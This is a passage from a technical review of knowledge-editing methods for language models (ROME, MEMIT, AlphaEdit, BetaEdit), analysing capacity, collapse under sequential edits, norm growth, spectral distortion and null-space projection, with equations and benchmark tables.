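With $d = 1{,}000$, this allows about 46,500 pairs, compared with 1,000 under exact insertion. The best matrix reaches this capacity by raising each correct score just above the highest score that the competing outputs are likely to reach by chance. Kohonen's sum of outer products is less efficient. According to *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026), earlier work showed that the sum succeeds when $d^2$ is much larger than $n(\log n)^4$, where $n$ is the number of pairs.

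So a batch larger than the key dimension doesn't necessarily fail. But the calculation assumes random keys and an otherwise empty matrix, whereas an editor has to preserve what the layer already does. The calculation also leaves out the later layers, which determine the model's answer.

### Overlap or dimension?

Gupta and colleagues' single-layer tests are the best way to compare the two limits, because spreading a change over several layers hides each layer's capacity. They tested batches of 4, 16, 64, 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 10,000 facts, so each limit lies between the last batch size that worked and the next size up.

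| Model | Key dimension | Largest batch that worked in one layer | Share of the dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 1,024 | 16% |
| Llama-2 7B | 11,008 | 256 | 2% |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 4,096 | 25% |

In all three models, performance suffered before the batch reached the dimension bound. Llama-2 took fewer facts than GPT-2 XL even though its bound is higher. Overlap among the new keys is probably part of the reason, since $D$ is nearly singular when some keys are close to being combinations of others. Two facts are enough to cause interference when they share a subject.

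There is less evidence from newer models. Batches of 1,000 are still common, and *CLM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for editing in Chinese and English, uses them with MEMIT on Llama, Qwen2 and Mistral models. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) wrote 10,000 facts into Llama-3 8B with PMET, a method related to MEMIT. The overall score, a harmonic mean of six measures, was 48.5 out of 100 on zsRE and 39.3 on CounterFact. Specificity was the main weakness, with one of its two measures at 20.7 on zsRE and 14.2 on CounterFact. MEMIT would probably score higher, because its efficacy on 100 distinct subjects in Llama-3 was 0.99 in Dong and colleagues' tests, compared with 0.46 for PMET.

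Kwon and colleagues made a batch of 5,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3.1 8B, about a third of its key dimension of 14,336. The damage was much worse when they estimated $C$ from Wikipedia than when they used the model's own text. Both runs had the same number of facts and the same key dimension, so the difference came from which existing keys the update protected. In this case at least, overlap between new and existing keys caused the damage long before the layer ran out of dimensions.

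## Why do models break down after many successive edits?

MEMIT can write thousands of facts at once, but the facts a model needs to learn usually arrive over time. A long series of ROME or MEMIT edits ruins a model, often after far fewer facts than MEMIT can write to the same layers in a single batch.

### Gradual decline, then collapse

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* describes how models usually break down. The experimenters drew four sets of 1,000 facts from CounterFact, with no subject appearing twice in a set, and used ROME to write each set into GPT-J one fact at a time. At first, nearly every new edit succeeded, but specificity fell steadily, the model forgot some of the earlier edits, and its scores on four language-understanding tasks gradually declined. Then, somewhere between about 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model forget almost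 all the earlier edits, fail all four tasks and become hard to edit further.

To test whether the long series of edits had caused the collapse, the experimenters wrote each fact that had triggered it into a fresh copy of the model. A single edit was enough to break the model. They call these "disabling edits". On average, a disabling edit changed the layer's weights about 400 times as much as an ordinary one.

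MEMIT's collapse, by contrast, depended on the earlier edits. MEMIT was also applied one fact at a time and lasted for about 1,400 edits, and the fact at which it collapsed did no unusual harm when written first.

### Collapse from a single edit

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested every edit in CounterFact, each on a fresh copy of the model, to find those that disable it. After each edit, they measured the model's perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives to each actual next token, so a perplexity of 50 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Unedited GPT-J scores about 50 on these sentences, and Yang and colleagues counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse.

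In 21,919 single edits per model, ROME caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2 7B. It caused none on zsRE. Average scores over thousands of single edits had not revealed these collapses because at most 0.4% of edits caused one.

The facts that disabled the two GPT models when edited mostly had subjects that were single common words at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada". In Llama-2, the subjects were mostly names ending in a full stop, such as "Joe Garagiola Sr."

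The cause was the mixing of two keys in the released ROME code. Write $\bar k$ for the key averaged over random prefixes and $k^\circ$ for the key from the plain prompt. According to *Rebuilding ROME*, the code computed

$$\Delta = (v_* - Wk^\circ)\,\frac{\bar k^T C^{-1}}{\bar k^T C^{-1} k^\circ}.$$

Multiplying this by $k^\circ$ gives exactly $v_* - Wk^\circ$, so the edit always works on the plain prompt. At any other key $k$, the code multiplies the change by $\bar k^T C^{-1}k \,/\, \bar k^T C^{-1}k^\circ$. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* found that the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary facts in GPT-2 XL and 0.04 for disabling ones, while the numerators differed only by a factor of about two. If $\bar k^T C^{-1}\bar k$ is about 10 for the disabling facts too, the edit changes the output at the averaged key by about 250 times the intended amount. Even a key with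 a correct leak ratio of 0.03 would receive more than seven times the full edit.

The denominator was so small because the first token of a text cannot draw on any other token, and in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J its key lies far from the keys that the same word produces later in a text. Llama-2, Mistral and Llama-3 put a special start token before every text, so the subject becomes the second token. When the experimenters removed the start token, these models collapsed too. The experimenters did not explain the few Llama-2 cases with a full stop.

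Using the averaged key throughout removed the collapses. For the facts whose edits had disabled GPT-2 XL, the worst perplexity after an edit fell from 26,085 to 70.7, compared with 68.8 for the unedited model. *Rebuilding ROME* also wrote 5,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J one after another. The table gives the scores, in percent, after the last edit.

| ROME code | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
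|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with mixed keys | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| Averaged key throughout | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |
| Plain-prompt key throughout | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 |

These sudden collapses reflect a coding error rather than how models store facts. If anything, the linear formula describes them well when given the wrong keys. But correcting the code did not stop the slow decline. Specificity was 80.6% when each fact went into a fresh model, but 59.5% after the full series of edits, and the updates kept growing as the edits went on.

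### Ruined models that pass the editing tests

Newer models break down too. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) wrote 1,000 CounterFact facts into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Anand used each editor's published settings, except for a smaller text sample to estimate the key covariance $C$. MEMIT wrote the facts in batches of 100. Anand then tested the models on MMLU, where guessing scores 25% because each question has four options. Where the table gives three scores, they come from runs that wrote the same facts in different orders.

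| Model | Editor | MMLU after 1,000 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 60.5, 61.0, 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaEdit | 27.5, 24.5, 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaEdit, batches of 50 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaEdit, batches of 200 | 57.5 |
| Mistral 7B | MEMIT | 24.3 |

AlphaEdit reduced Qwen to guessing in two of three edit orders, and MEMIT did the same to Mistral but not to Qwen. Throughout, edit success stayed at 1.00 and the scores for neighbouring facts looked normal. AlphaEdit was designed for long series of edits, so its failure on Qwen, where plain MEMIT did not fail, is surprising. The smaller text sample may have contributed, although both editors used it.

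The editing tests miss the damage because they evaluate the model on the fact that was just edited. The edited prompt produces a key very close to the one used in the formula, so the layer returns nearly the intended value for that prompt even if its outputs for other keys have degraded. MMLU can detect the damage because each question contains dozens of tokens, and the layer's output has to be usable at every one.

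CounterFact's scoring makes this worse, because a model that has lost all its knowledge still scores about 50% on every measure. After 10,000 successive ROME edits in the MEMIT experiments of 2022, all three of GPT-J's scores were close to 50%. The model was probably guessing, though the specificity score alone might suggest only a moderate loss.

Yang and colleagues describe a single ROME edit that changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. Afterward, GPT-2 XL had a perfect specificity score on the one prompt tested, but its perplexity was 6,275 and it scored 54.6% on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense. After another single edit, which moved Vanderbilt University to Toronto, specificity was zero, but perplexity and the PIQA score were unchanged.

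MMLU can also fail to detect damage. Anand gave the models documents that agreed or conflicted with their stored knowledge of unedited facts. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, Qwen's accuracy on questions with conflicting retrieved documents fell from 59.2% to 45.4%, although its MMLU score fell by only about two points. A carefully tuned low-rank fine-tuning method left the MMLU score unchanged but lowered the same accuracy to 47.1%.

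### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for the decline that remains when the keys are consistent. The linear-memory account predicts only some of them.

| Explanation | What accumulates | Does the linear account predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Crosstalk | Leaks from each edit onto the keys of other facts | Yes, through the leak ratio |
| Norm growth | The overall size of the edited matrix | It predicts the growth, but not that size alone does harm |
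| Spectral distortion | Changes along the directions in which the original matrix acts most strongly | No |
| Amplification in weak directions | Changes along output directions that normally vary little | No |

### Crosstalk

Suppose each edit changes the output at its own key by a vector of length $d$, and its leak ratio at some old key is about $\ell$. If the leaks point in unrelated directions, they add up like a random walk, and after $n$ edits the output at the old key has moved by about $\sqrt{n}\,\ell d$. If they all point the same way, it has moved by about $n\ell d$. With the ratio of 0.03 that Guo, Mao and Guo found for neighbouring subjects, the total shift is as large as one full edit after about 1,100 unrelated leaks or 33 aligned ones. Most pairs of facts probably overlap less than neighbours do, so real models should tolerate more edits than this.

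The calculation explains the slow phase well. Specificity should fall steadily, and the model should lose earlier edits even though no subject is edited twice. The calculation doesn't explain a sudden collapse, because the output of a linear layer changes smoothly. A collapse has to come from the later layers or from the editor, which computes each new key and value inside a model that earlier edits have damaged.

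*On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) treats this build-up as noise. The best test of this is to write the same facts in one batch and in a series, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* with 10,000 CounterFact facts in Llama-3 8B. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 facts written in a series, losing edit success and accuracy on a sentiment-classification task. When the facts were written in a single batch, all 10,000 still worked and the model kept its general ability.

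So Llama-3 could store the facts, but it broke down because of how the updates accumulated. This is expected from crosstalk, since a series of independent updates, unlike a batch solution, doesn't separate overlapping keys. Liu and colleagues also derived a rule for making edits one at a time that gives exactly the batch result, by keeping a running total of the keys of earlier edits. The comparison doesn't isolate the leak ratio, however, because in a batch the editor also finds every key and value in an undamaged model.

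Anand's results for AlphaEdit also suggest that more successive updates do more damage. Batches of 50 required 20 successive updates and left Qwen at 22.8% on MMLU, while batches of 200 required only five and left it at 57.5%. But changing only the order of the facts moved the score from 24.5% to 51.8%, so one run at each batch size is weak evidence.

A control experiment by Anand suggests that the values matter as much as the keys. Anand reassigned the new answers at random among the 1,000 facts, so that a question about a city might get the answer to a question about a language. After the MEMIT edits, Qwen scored 28.3% on MMLU with the shuffled answers and 60.5% with the proper ones. The edited subjects were the same, so at least the first batch had the same keys and leak ratios. In the leak formula, the damage is the ratio times the size of the change, and mismatched answers may need larger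 changes. The result is therefore consistent with the linear account, though it could not have been predicted from key overlap alone.

The other result, from Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *More Edits, More Stable*, is that the editors that keep working longest all normalize the gradients in their search for values, using statistics collected over earlier edits. Models collapsed immediately when this step was removed. With normalization, early edits sometimes made later ones more likely to succeed, whereas simple crosstalk would have the opposite effect. Ma and colleagues prove that normalization, combined with a penalty on large weights, keeps successive updates bounded and nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular updates interfere little, so the finding fits an account in which interference causes the damage, even though normalization acts on the search for values.

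### Growth of the weight norm

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, wrote 10,000 facts into Llama-3 8B in batches of 100. The norms of the edited matrices (a norm here is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries) grew to more than ten times their original size with MEMIT and to twice their original size with AlphaEdit. No other MLP matrix in the model had a comparably large norm.

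MEMIT's formula shows how fast the norm can grow. Let $A = \lambda C$ be the matrix that protects old behaviour, with smallest eigenvalue $a_{min}$. For one fact with needed change $r$, the update is

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,k^T A^{-1}}{1 + k^T A^{-1}k}.$$

The update is largest when $k$ points along the weakest direction of $A$. If $k$ has length $s$ there, the norm of the update is $\|r\|\, s/(a_{min} + s^2)$, which peaks at $s = \sqrt{a_{min}}$. Hence

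$$\|\Delta\| \le \frac{\|r\|}{2\sqrt{a_{min}}}.$$

After $n$ edits, the total change can be up to $n$ times this bound. Liu and colleagues prove that this linear growth is the worst case for editors that ignore earlier edits. For editors that protect the keys of earlier edits, the bound grows only logarithmically, and for their batch-equivalent rule it does not grow with the number of edits. The weakest key directions are dangerous because a small $a_{min}$ raises the bound and allows large updates.

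Gupta and colleagues argue that growth in the edited matrix harms the model because a larger matrix produces larger outputs, which outweigh what the other layers add to the residual stream. They call this "importance hacking". On this view, it is partly why the edits succeed, but it also makes the model lose abilities that depend on the other layers. ROME's unusually high confidence is consistent with this explanation. Unedited models assigned an average probability of 39% to 52% to facts they had already learned, while models edited with the batch version of ROME assigned 92% to 99% to new facts.

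The evidence on activations is contradictory, though. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that the norm of the edited matrix rose with every method tried, including fine-tuning a single layer, but that activations after the edited layers became steadily smaller. Both findings could be true if the layer's larger outputs partly cancel what is already in the residual stream. If so, the edited layers do not simply overwhelm the others.

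To test the effect of size, Anand added random low-rank noise to Qwen's layers, matching the size of an editor's changes in each layer. The MMLU score was 62.5%, almost the same as before, so changes of the same size can be harmless or harmful depending on their direction. Stronger noise eventually lowered the score to 37.3%, so size still matters beyond some point.

One of two remedies that Gupta and colleagues also tried is to stop the search for a value as soon as the new answer becomes the most probable one in every context used, instead of pushing its probability towards 1. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3 with AlphaEdit, this early stop raised efficacy from 72.7% to 88.4% and generalization from 63.4% to 82.1%, but specificity only from 52.9% to 56.5%. It also delayed the loss of general ability with MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The early stop doesn't change the formula for the weights, so it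 presumably helps by making the changes smaller, which should reduce crosstalk according to the crosstalk formula.

The other remedy is a penalty on the norm, $\mu\|\Delta\|^2$. It adds $\mu I$ to the matrix that MEMIT inverts, which raises the matrix's smallest eigenvalue and so lowers the bound above. Gupta and colleagues combine both remedies in a method called ENCORE, and report 10,000 successive edits without loss of general ability. The penalty reduces both the norm and the leaks into weakly protected directions, so its success doesn't show which of them caused the damage.

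### Distortion of the strongest directions

Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple maps,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T,$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular input directions, the $u_i$ are perpendicular output directions, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how strongly the matrix acts on each. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, propose that editing ruins a model by disturbing the maps with the largest singular values.

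Their evidence comes from three experiments on Llama-3 8B. First, they rebuilt the MLP matrices from only the strongest rank-one maps, enough to cover 5% of the sum of the singular values, and the model kept about 63% of its original performance on four language-understanding tasks. Second, they added random changes of equal norm to different parts of the spectrum. Performance dropped sharply when they changed the strongest input directions and barely dropped when they changed the weakest. Third, they used MEMIT to write 2,000 CounterFact facts in 20 rounds of 100. Performance held until about round 10 and had collapsed almost completely by round 20, when the strongest singular directions were nearly perpendicular to the original ones.

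The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because the overall similarity between the strongest part of the matrix and its original version dropped sharply only after about round 15, when the model was already failing. The rotation of individual directions is also hard to interpret. Suppose $W = \mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ and an edit adds 5 to the lower right entry, giving $\mathrm{diag}(3, 6)$. The strongest direction switches from the first axis to the second, so its similarity to the original falls from 1 to 0, but the output for the first axis doesn't change. A series of edits that greatly enlarges the matrix can cause this kind of rotation without damaging the old maps, so part of the spectral change may be norm growth measured in another way.

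An intervention by Zhang and colleagues gives better evidence. Their method, REVIVE, removes from each update everything that reads from one of the strongest input directions or writes to one of the strongest output directions. After 10,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3, MEMIT's efficacy was 83.5% with this filter, whereas MEMIT alone had degraded rapidly. Protecting these directions clearly helps, but removing part of an update also reduces its norm.

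In the linear account, a direction matters only through the keys that use it. If the disturbance to ordinary text is the average of $\|\Delta k\|^2$, it depends only on $\Delta$ and $C$, not on the singular values of $W$. The linear and spectral accounts agree if the directions on which $W$ acts most strongly are also the ones that ordinary keys use most. The spectral result would then be crosstalk with everything stored in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues' perturbation test cannot show whether this is the case, because it varied only the singular directions. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* mentions a related proposal, PRUNE, which attributes the breakdown to the ratio between the matrix's largest and smallest singular values and limits that ratio's growth.

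### Amplification in weak directions

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, look at the other end of the spectrum. They start from the layer's outputs over $n$ inputs and find the perpendicular directions along which these outputs vary. Along direction $k$, with singular value $\sigma_k$, the typical size of an output is $\sigma_k/\sqrt n$. If an edit shifts the output by $c_k$ along that direction, the relative change is

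$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt n\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

A shift of 0.1 is 1% of the typical size along a direction where that size is 10, but 100 times the typical size along a direction where it is 0.001. If successive edits cause shifts in the same direction, $R_k$ grows in proportion to the number of edits. Ren and colleagues argue that such distortions pass through the later layers and eventually destroy the model's ability to reason.

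Measurements show that language models have very weak directions. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1 8B, the largest singular value was 40 million times the smallest. That ratio is near the limit of single-precision arithmetic, so the smallest values may be little more than rounding error. Most directions in that layer were in use, though, with an effective rank of 3,099 out of 4,096.

The evidence linking $R_k$ to model behaviour is correlational. As the median $R_k$ rose over a series of edits, the success rate on edited facts fell, with rank correlations of −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. For AlphaEdit, the correlation was −0.20 and not statistically significant. Any two quantities that change steadily as edits accumulate will correlate, so the figures for MEMIT and ROME are weak evidence that a rising $R_k$ causes the decline. Ren and colleagues say that a large $R_k$ does not by itself imply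 failure, and they call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis.

Zhang and colleagues' perturbation test fits poorly with this explanation. When they applied equal changes across the spectrum, the weak directions mattered least, on both the input and output sides. The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because one defines its directions from the weights and the other from the layer's outputs. But even a very large relative change can have no effect if later layers hardly use the direction.

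The linear-memory account doesn't answer this question, because it describes the model only up to the layer's output. An editor would have to choose a different value vector to avoid weak output directions. Weighting those directions more heavily in ROME's least-squares objective wouldn't help, since Kwon and colleagues proved that such weights drop out of the solution.

### A comparison with retrieval

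Ren and colleagues' argument applies to any method that changes the weights, so they compared several editors with SCR, which keeps new facts as text and puts the relevant ones into the prompt. They let the models answer freely and had another language model judge the answers. The table gives percentages for zsRE facts in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length. Each cell shows the result for single edits, then for a series of edits.

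| Method | Edited question | Paraphrase | Consequences of the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 36.0 → 1.0 | 42.0 → 0.0 | 18.0 → 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 → 46.0 | 24.0 → 35.0 | 8.9 → 7.6 |
| SCR | 85.0 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 90.0 | 41.9 → 45.3 |

The editing methods performed poorly even before the successive edits began. In some failures, the edited model gave the new answer at first, then returned to the old one as it reasoned. ROME lowered average accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.7 points after 10 successive edits, and to close to zero after 100. AlphaEdit barely affected accuracy.

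ROME doesn't always fail so fast. Yang and colleagues wrote 107 randomly chosen CounterFact facts into Llama-2 7B, one after another, and its PIQA score fell only from 78.5% to 78.0%. With 107 disabling facts, it fell to 54.0%. How many edits it takes to break a model therefore depends heavily on the model and the facts, so a result such as "fails after 100 edits" doesn't transfer to other settings.

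SCR does not change the model's weights, so a long series of edits cannot degrade them. Unlike an edited matrix, it slows down answers, because the system must search its store for every question and the model must read a longer prompt.

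## Can edits be confined to directions that existing facts do not use?

A long series of edits ruins a model partly because each edit also changes the outputs for keys that other text uses. An editor could avoid this by changing the output matrix only along key directions that existing facts never use. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) builds an editor on this idea. The editor's success would also be evidence that the layer is a linear memory, because a linear memory with spare dimensions should accept new key-value pairs there without changing the old ones.

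### The projection and its guarantee

Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys that existing text produces at a layer. The null space of $K_0^\top$ is the set of directions orthogonal to all these keys. A weight change that acts only on those directions does not change the layer's output for any key in $K_0$.

AlphaEdit finds these directions from the key covariance $C$. If $q$ is a unit eigenvector of $C$, its eigenvalue $s = q^TCq$ is the average of $(q \cdot k)^2$ over the sampled keys $k$, so a small eigenvalue means that these keys typically have little component along $q$. AlphaEdit takes the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero as the columns of a matrix $U_0$ and forms the projector $P = U_0U_0^T$. Multiplying a key by $P$ keeps only the part that lies in these little-used directions.

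Every update then has the form $\Delta P$. If $PK_0 = 0$,

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta(PK_0) = WK_0,$$

so the layer returns the same values as before for all the sampled keys, however large $\Delta$ is and however many edits follow.

Like MEMIT, AlphaEdit estimates $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia. Fang and colleagues note that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, so they treat any eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero. BetaEdit, a successor, gives AlphaEdit's cutoff as 0.02. The proof requires exact zeros, so the guarantee is only approximate.

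To write new facts with keys $K$ and values $V$, AlphaEdit minimizes

$$\|(W + \Delta P)K - V\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2,$$

where the columns of $K_p$ are the keys of earlier edits. The last term protects those edits, and the middle term keeps the weight change small. MEMIT's penalty on changes to ordinary text is missing because the projection is supposed to make it unnecessary. With $R = V - WK$, the weight change is

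$$\Delta P = RK^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + KK^TP + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

For a single fact with key $k_*$ and needed change $r$, and no earlier edits, this becomes

$$\Delta P = \frac{r\,(Pk_*)^T}{\lambda + \|Pk_*\|^2}, \qquad \ell(k) = \frac{k_*^TPk}{k_*^TPk_*}.$$

AlphaEdit's leak ratio is the same as ROME's, with $P$ in place of $C^{-1}$. ROME penalizes edits along each direction in proportion to how much text uses it, while AlphaEdit excludes the most used directions entirely and allows all the others equally.

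### Back to two dimensions

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the memory held four copies of the key $(1, 0)$ and one of $(0, 1)$, and the edit was at $k_* = (0.6, 0.8)$. If we protect $(1, 0)$ completely, the projector keeps only the second coordinate, so $Pk_* = (0, 0.8)$ and $k_*^TPk_* = 0.64$. The leak is then 0 to $(1, 0)$ and $0.8/0.64 = 1.25$ to $(0, 1)$.

| Method | Leak to $(1, 0)$ | Leak to $(0, 1)$ | Total squared leak over the five keys |
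|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.08 |
| ROME, using $C$ | 0.21 | 1.10 | 1.37 |
| Projection that protects $(1, 0)$ | 0 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Projection that protects both keys | – | – | No edit possible |

The little-used key's value changes from $(0, 1)$ to $(0.5, 0)$. Protecting both keys makes $P$ zero, which leaves no direction to write in. A projection therefore does no harm only if existing facts do not use the directions it leaves open. A layer with thousands of dimensions might have some unused directions.

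### The reported results

Fang and colleagues wrote 2,000 facts into three models in 20 successive batches of 100. These are the resulting CounterFact scores in percent, with efficacy scored by the CounterFact rule.

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
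| GPT-J | None | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 |

AlphaEdit beat MEMIT on every score, by the widest margin on Llama-3. Llama-3's scores on six language tasks also held steady through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, whereas they fell close to zero after 2,000 edits with other editors. Fang and colleagues also improved MEMIT and two similar editors by adding the projection to them.

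Specificity is harder to reconcile with the guarantee, because it fell by 22 points on Llama-3, 12 on GPT-2 XL and 8 on GPT-J. If the projection had protected everything the layer stored, facts about neighbouring subjects would not have changed. Either the neighbours' keys use directions that the Wikipedia sample missed, or the directions left open to edits were not empty.

### Are any directions unused?

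*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that $C$ is typically full-rank, with all eigenvalues positive, so its true null space contains only the zero vector. ROME's derivation already implied this, because it inverts $C$, which is possible only if no key direction is completely unused. AlphaEdit needs completely unused directions to exist, yet both methods estimate $C$ from the same kind of sample.

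Liu and colleagues compared the layer's outputs for the sampled keys before and after 2,000 successive edits to Llama-3 8B. With AlphaEdit, which should have left these outputs unchanged, the difference grew as edits accumulated and was often larger than with MEMIT.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that only a few dozen eigenvalues exceeded the cutoff in Llama-3 8B, so the projector $P$ was almost the identity matrix, which leaves every key unchanged. They found the same in the other models they edited.

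A covariance can be full rank and have only a few dozen large eigenvalues, because full rank requires only that every eigenvalue be above zero. A few dozen directions each carry a lot of activity, and thousands each carry a little. The small amounts add up, because the average squared length of the part of a key that $P$ keeps is the sum of the kept eigenvalues. If 14,000 directions had eigenvalues of 0.001, each would look empty, but together they would hold an average squared length of 14.

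This also suggests why AlphaEdit can leak more than MEMIT. In Liu and colleagues' settings, MEMIT penalizes a weight change along a direction with eigenvalue $s$ by $15{,}000\,s$ times its squared size. AlphaEdit blocks the change if $s$ is above the cutoff and otherwise penalizes it by 10 times its squared size, regardless of $s$.

| Eigenvalue of the direction | MEMIT's penalty | AlphaEdit's penalty |
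|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | No change allowed |
| 0.01 | 150 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 1.5 | 10 |

For eigenvalues between about 0.0007 and the cutoff, AlphaEdit protects existing text less than MEMIT does. This range is the obvious place to look for the source of the leak, but nobody has reported how much of the leak comes from it.

### Remembering earlier edits

AlphaEdit also differs from the original MEMIT by including a term that protects the keys of earlier edits. Liu and colleagues call editors with such a term history-aware, and their tests suggest that the term accounts for much of what AlphaEdit seemed to gain from the projection.

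In the earlier example of two overlapping keys, solving for both facts together removed most of the leakage between them. An editor that writes the facts one at a time can protect the first fact equally well by adding its key to the matrix it inverts when writing the second.

Protecting old edits may also help preserve a model's general abilities by limiting how much the weights change overall. Liu and colleagues prove that, if successive updates never point in opposing directions, a series of edits changes the weights less in total under the history-aware version of MEMIT than under the version that ignores earlier edits. Without the history, overlapping edits keep adding to the same weights, while the history-aware version removes the overlap before writing each edit.

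Their experiments back this up. After 2,000 single edits to Llama-3 with no memory, efficacy was 0% and the MMLU score was 10%. With memory, the figures were 95.6% and 59.8%. (Liu and colleagues report MMLU as a macro-averaged F1 score, on which a model that always picks the same letter gets about 10%.)

Reducing the weight change isn't enough by itself. Liu and colleagues doubled MEMIT's penalty on ordinary text, replaced the remembered keys with the keys of randomly chosen subjects, and deleted the small entries of each update. All three reduced the total weight change somewhat, but edits succeeded less often. The random-key version is the most informative because it protects just as many keys. The editor needs to protect the keys it has actually used, as the linear account predicts.

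The account also predicts that memory should fail when the keys of different facts overlap heavily. This happens when the editor takes its keys from the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". After 300 edits to Llama-3 made this way, efficacy was 54.7% even with memory, compared with 96.8% for edits at the subject. After 2,000 such edits, the model was ruined with or without memory.

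### Repairing the projection

BetaEdit restores MEMIT's penalty on changing the layer's outputs for ordinary text, to limit the changes that the imperfect projection lets through. It also recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits to cover the keys of earlier edits as well as the Wikipedia sample.

Liu and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on up to 10,000 CounterFact facts, written one at a time. They also gave MEMIT a memory of earlier edits, so the two methods differ only in that MEMIT uses a soft penalty and AlphaEdit uses a projection. The table gives efficacy, the percentage of edits for which the new answer is the model's top prediction.

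| Model | Editor | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | MEMIT | 97.0 | 85.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | BetaEdit | 98.0 | 90.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 97.8 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
| GPT-J | BetaEdit | 98.8 | 96.6 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
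| Llama-3 8B | BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 |

On Llama-3 and Qwen3, the soft penalty kept working through more edits than the projection that was meant to improve on it, but the projection did better on GPT-J. BetaEdit's additions made little difference on GPT-J, where removing either one left efficacy at about 96% after 5,000 edits. On Llama-3, removing either one reduced efficacy to zero after the same number of edits.

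The projection is still useful once it covers earlier edits. When Liu and colleagues added the refreshed projector to MEMIT and two related methods, all three kept working through 10,000 edits. In this case the projector protects directions that the editor itself has filled, so the benefit is evidence of how edits interfere with one another more than of how pretraining arranged the layer.

### Switching the projector off

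If the projector $P$ is nearly the identity, AlphaEdit should work about as well without it. Yang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3 8B, using 1,000 CounterFact facts in batches of 100. Over most of the range of $\lambda$, efficacy, generalization and specificity were almost the same with and without $P$.

Changing $\lambda$ had a much larger effect. With $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude over the series, and all three scores collapsed. With $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the size of the updates spiked sharply but temporarily. With $\lambda$ at $10^{-3}$ or above, it stayed bounded.

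Here $\lambda$ replaces the smallest eigenvalue in the earlier bound on the size of a single update. The bound is half the length of the needed change when $\lambda = 1$ and 158 times that length when $\lambda = 10^{-5}$. An oversized update damages the model, which can make the next needed change larger.

Yang and colleagues conclude that regularization, not projection, is mainly responsible for AlphaEdit's stability. This is right, but once the regularization strength $\lambda$ is large enough to keep edits stable, raising it further has little effect. Raising it from $10^{-3}$ to 1 changed the average of the three scores by 0.8 points on Llama-3. On Qwen2.5, the averages varied by 1.6 points over the same range.

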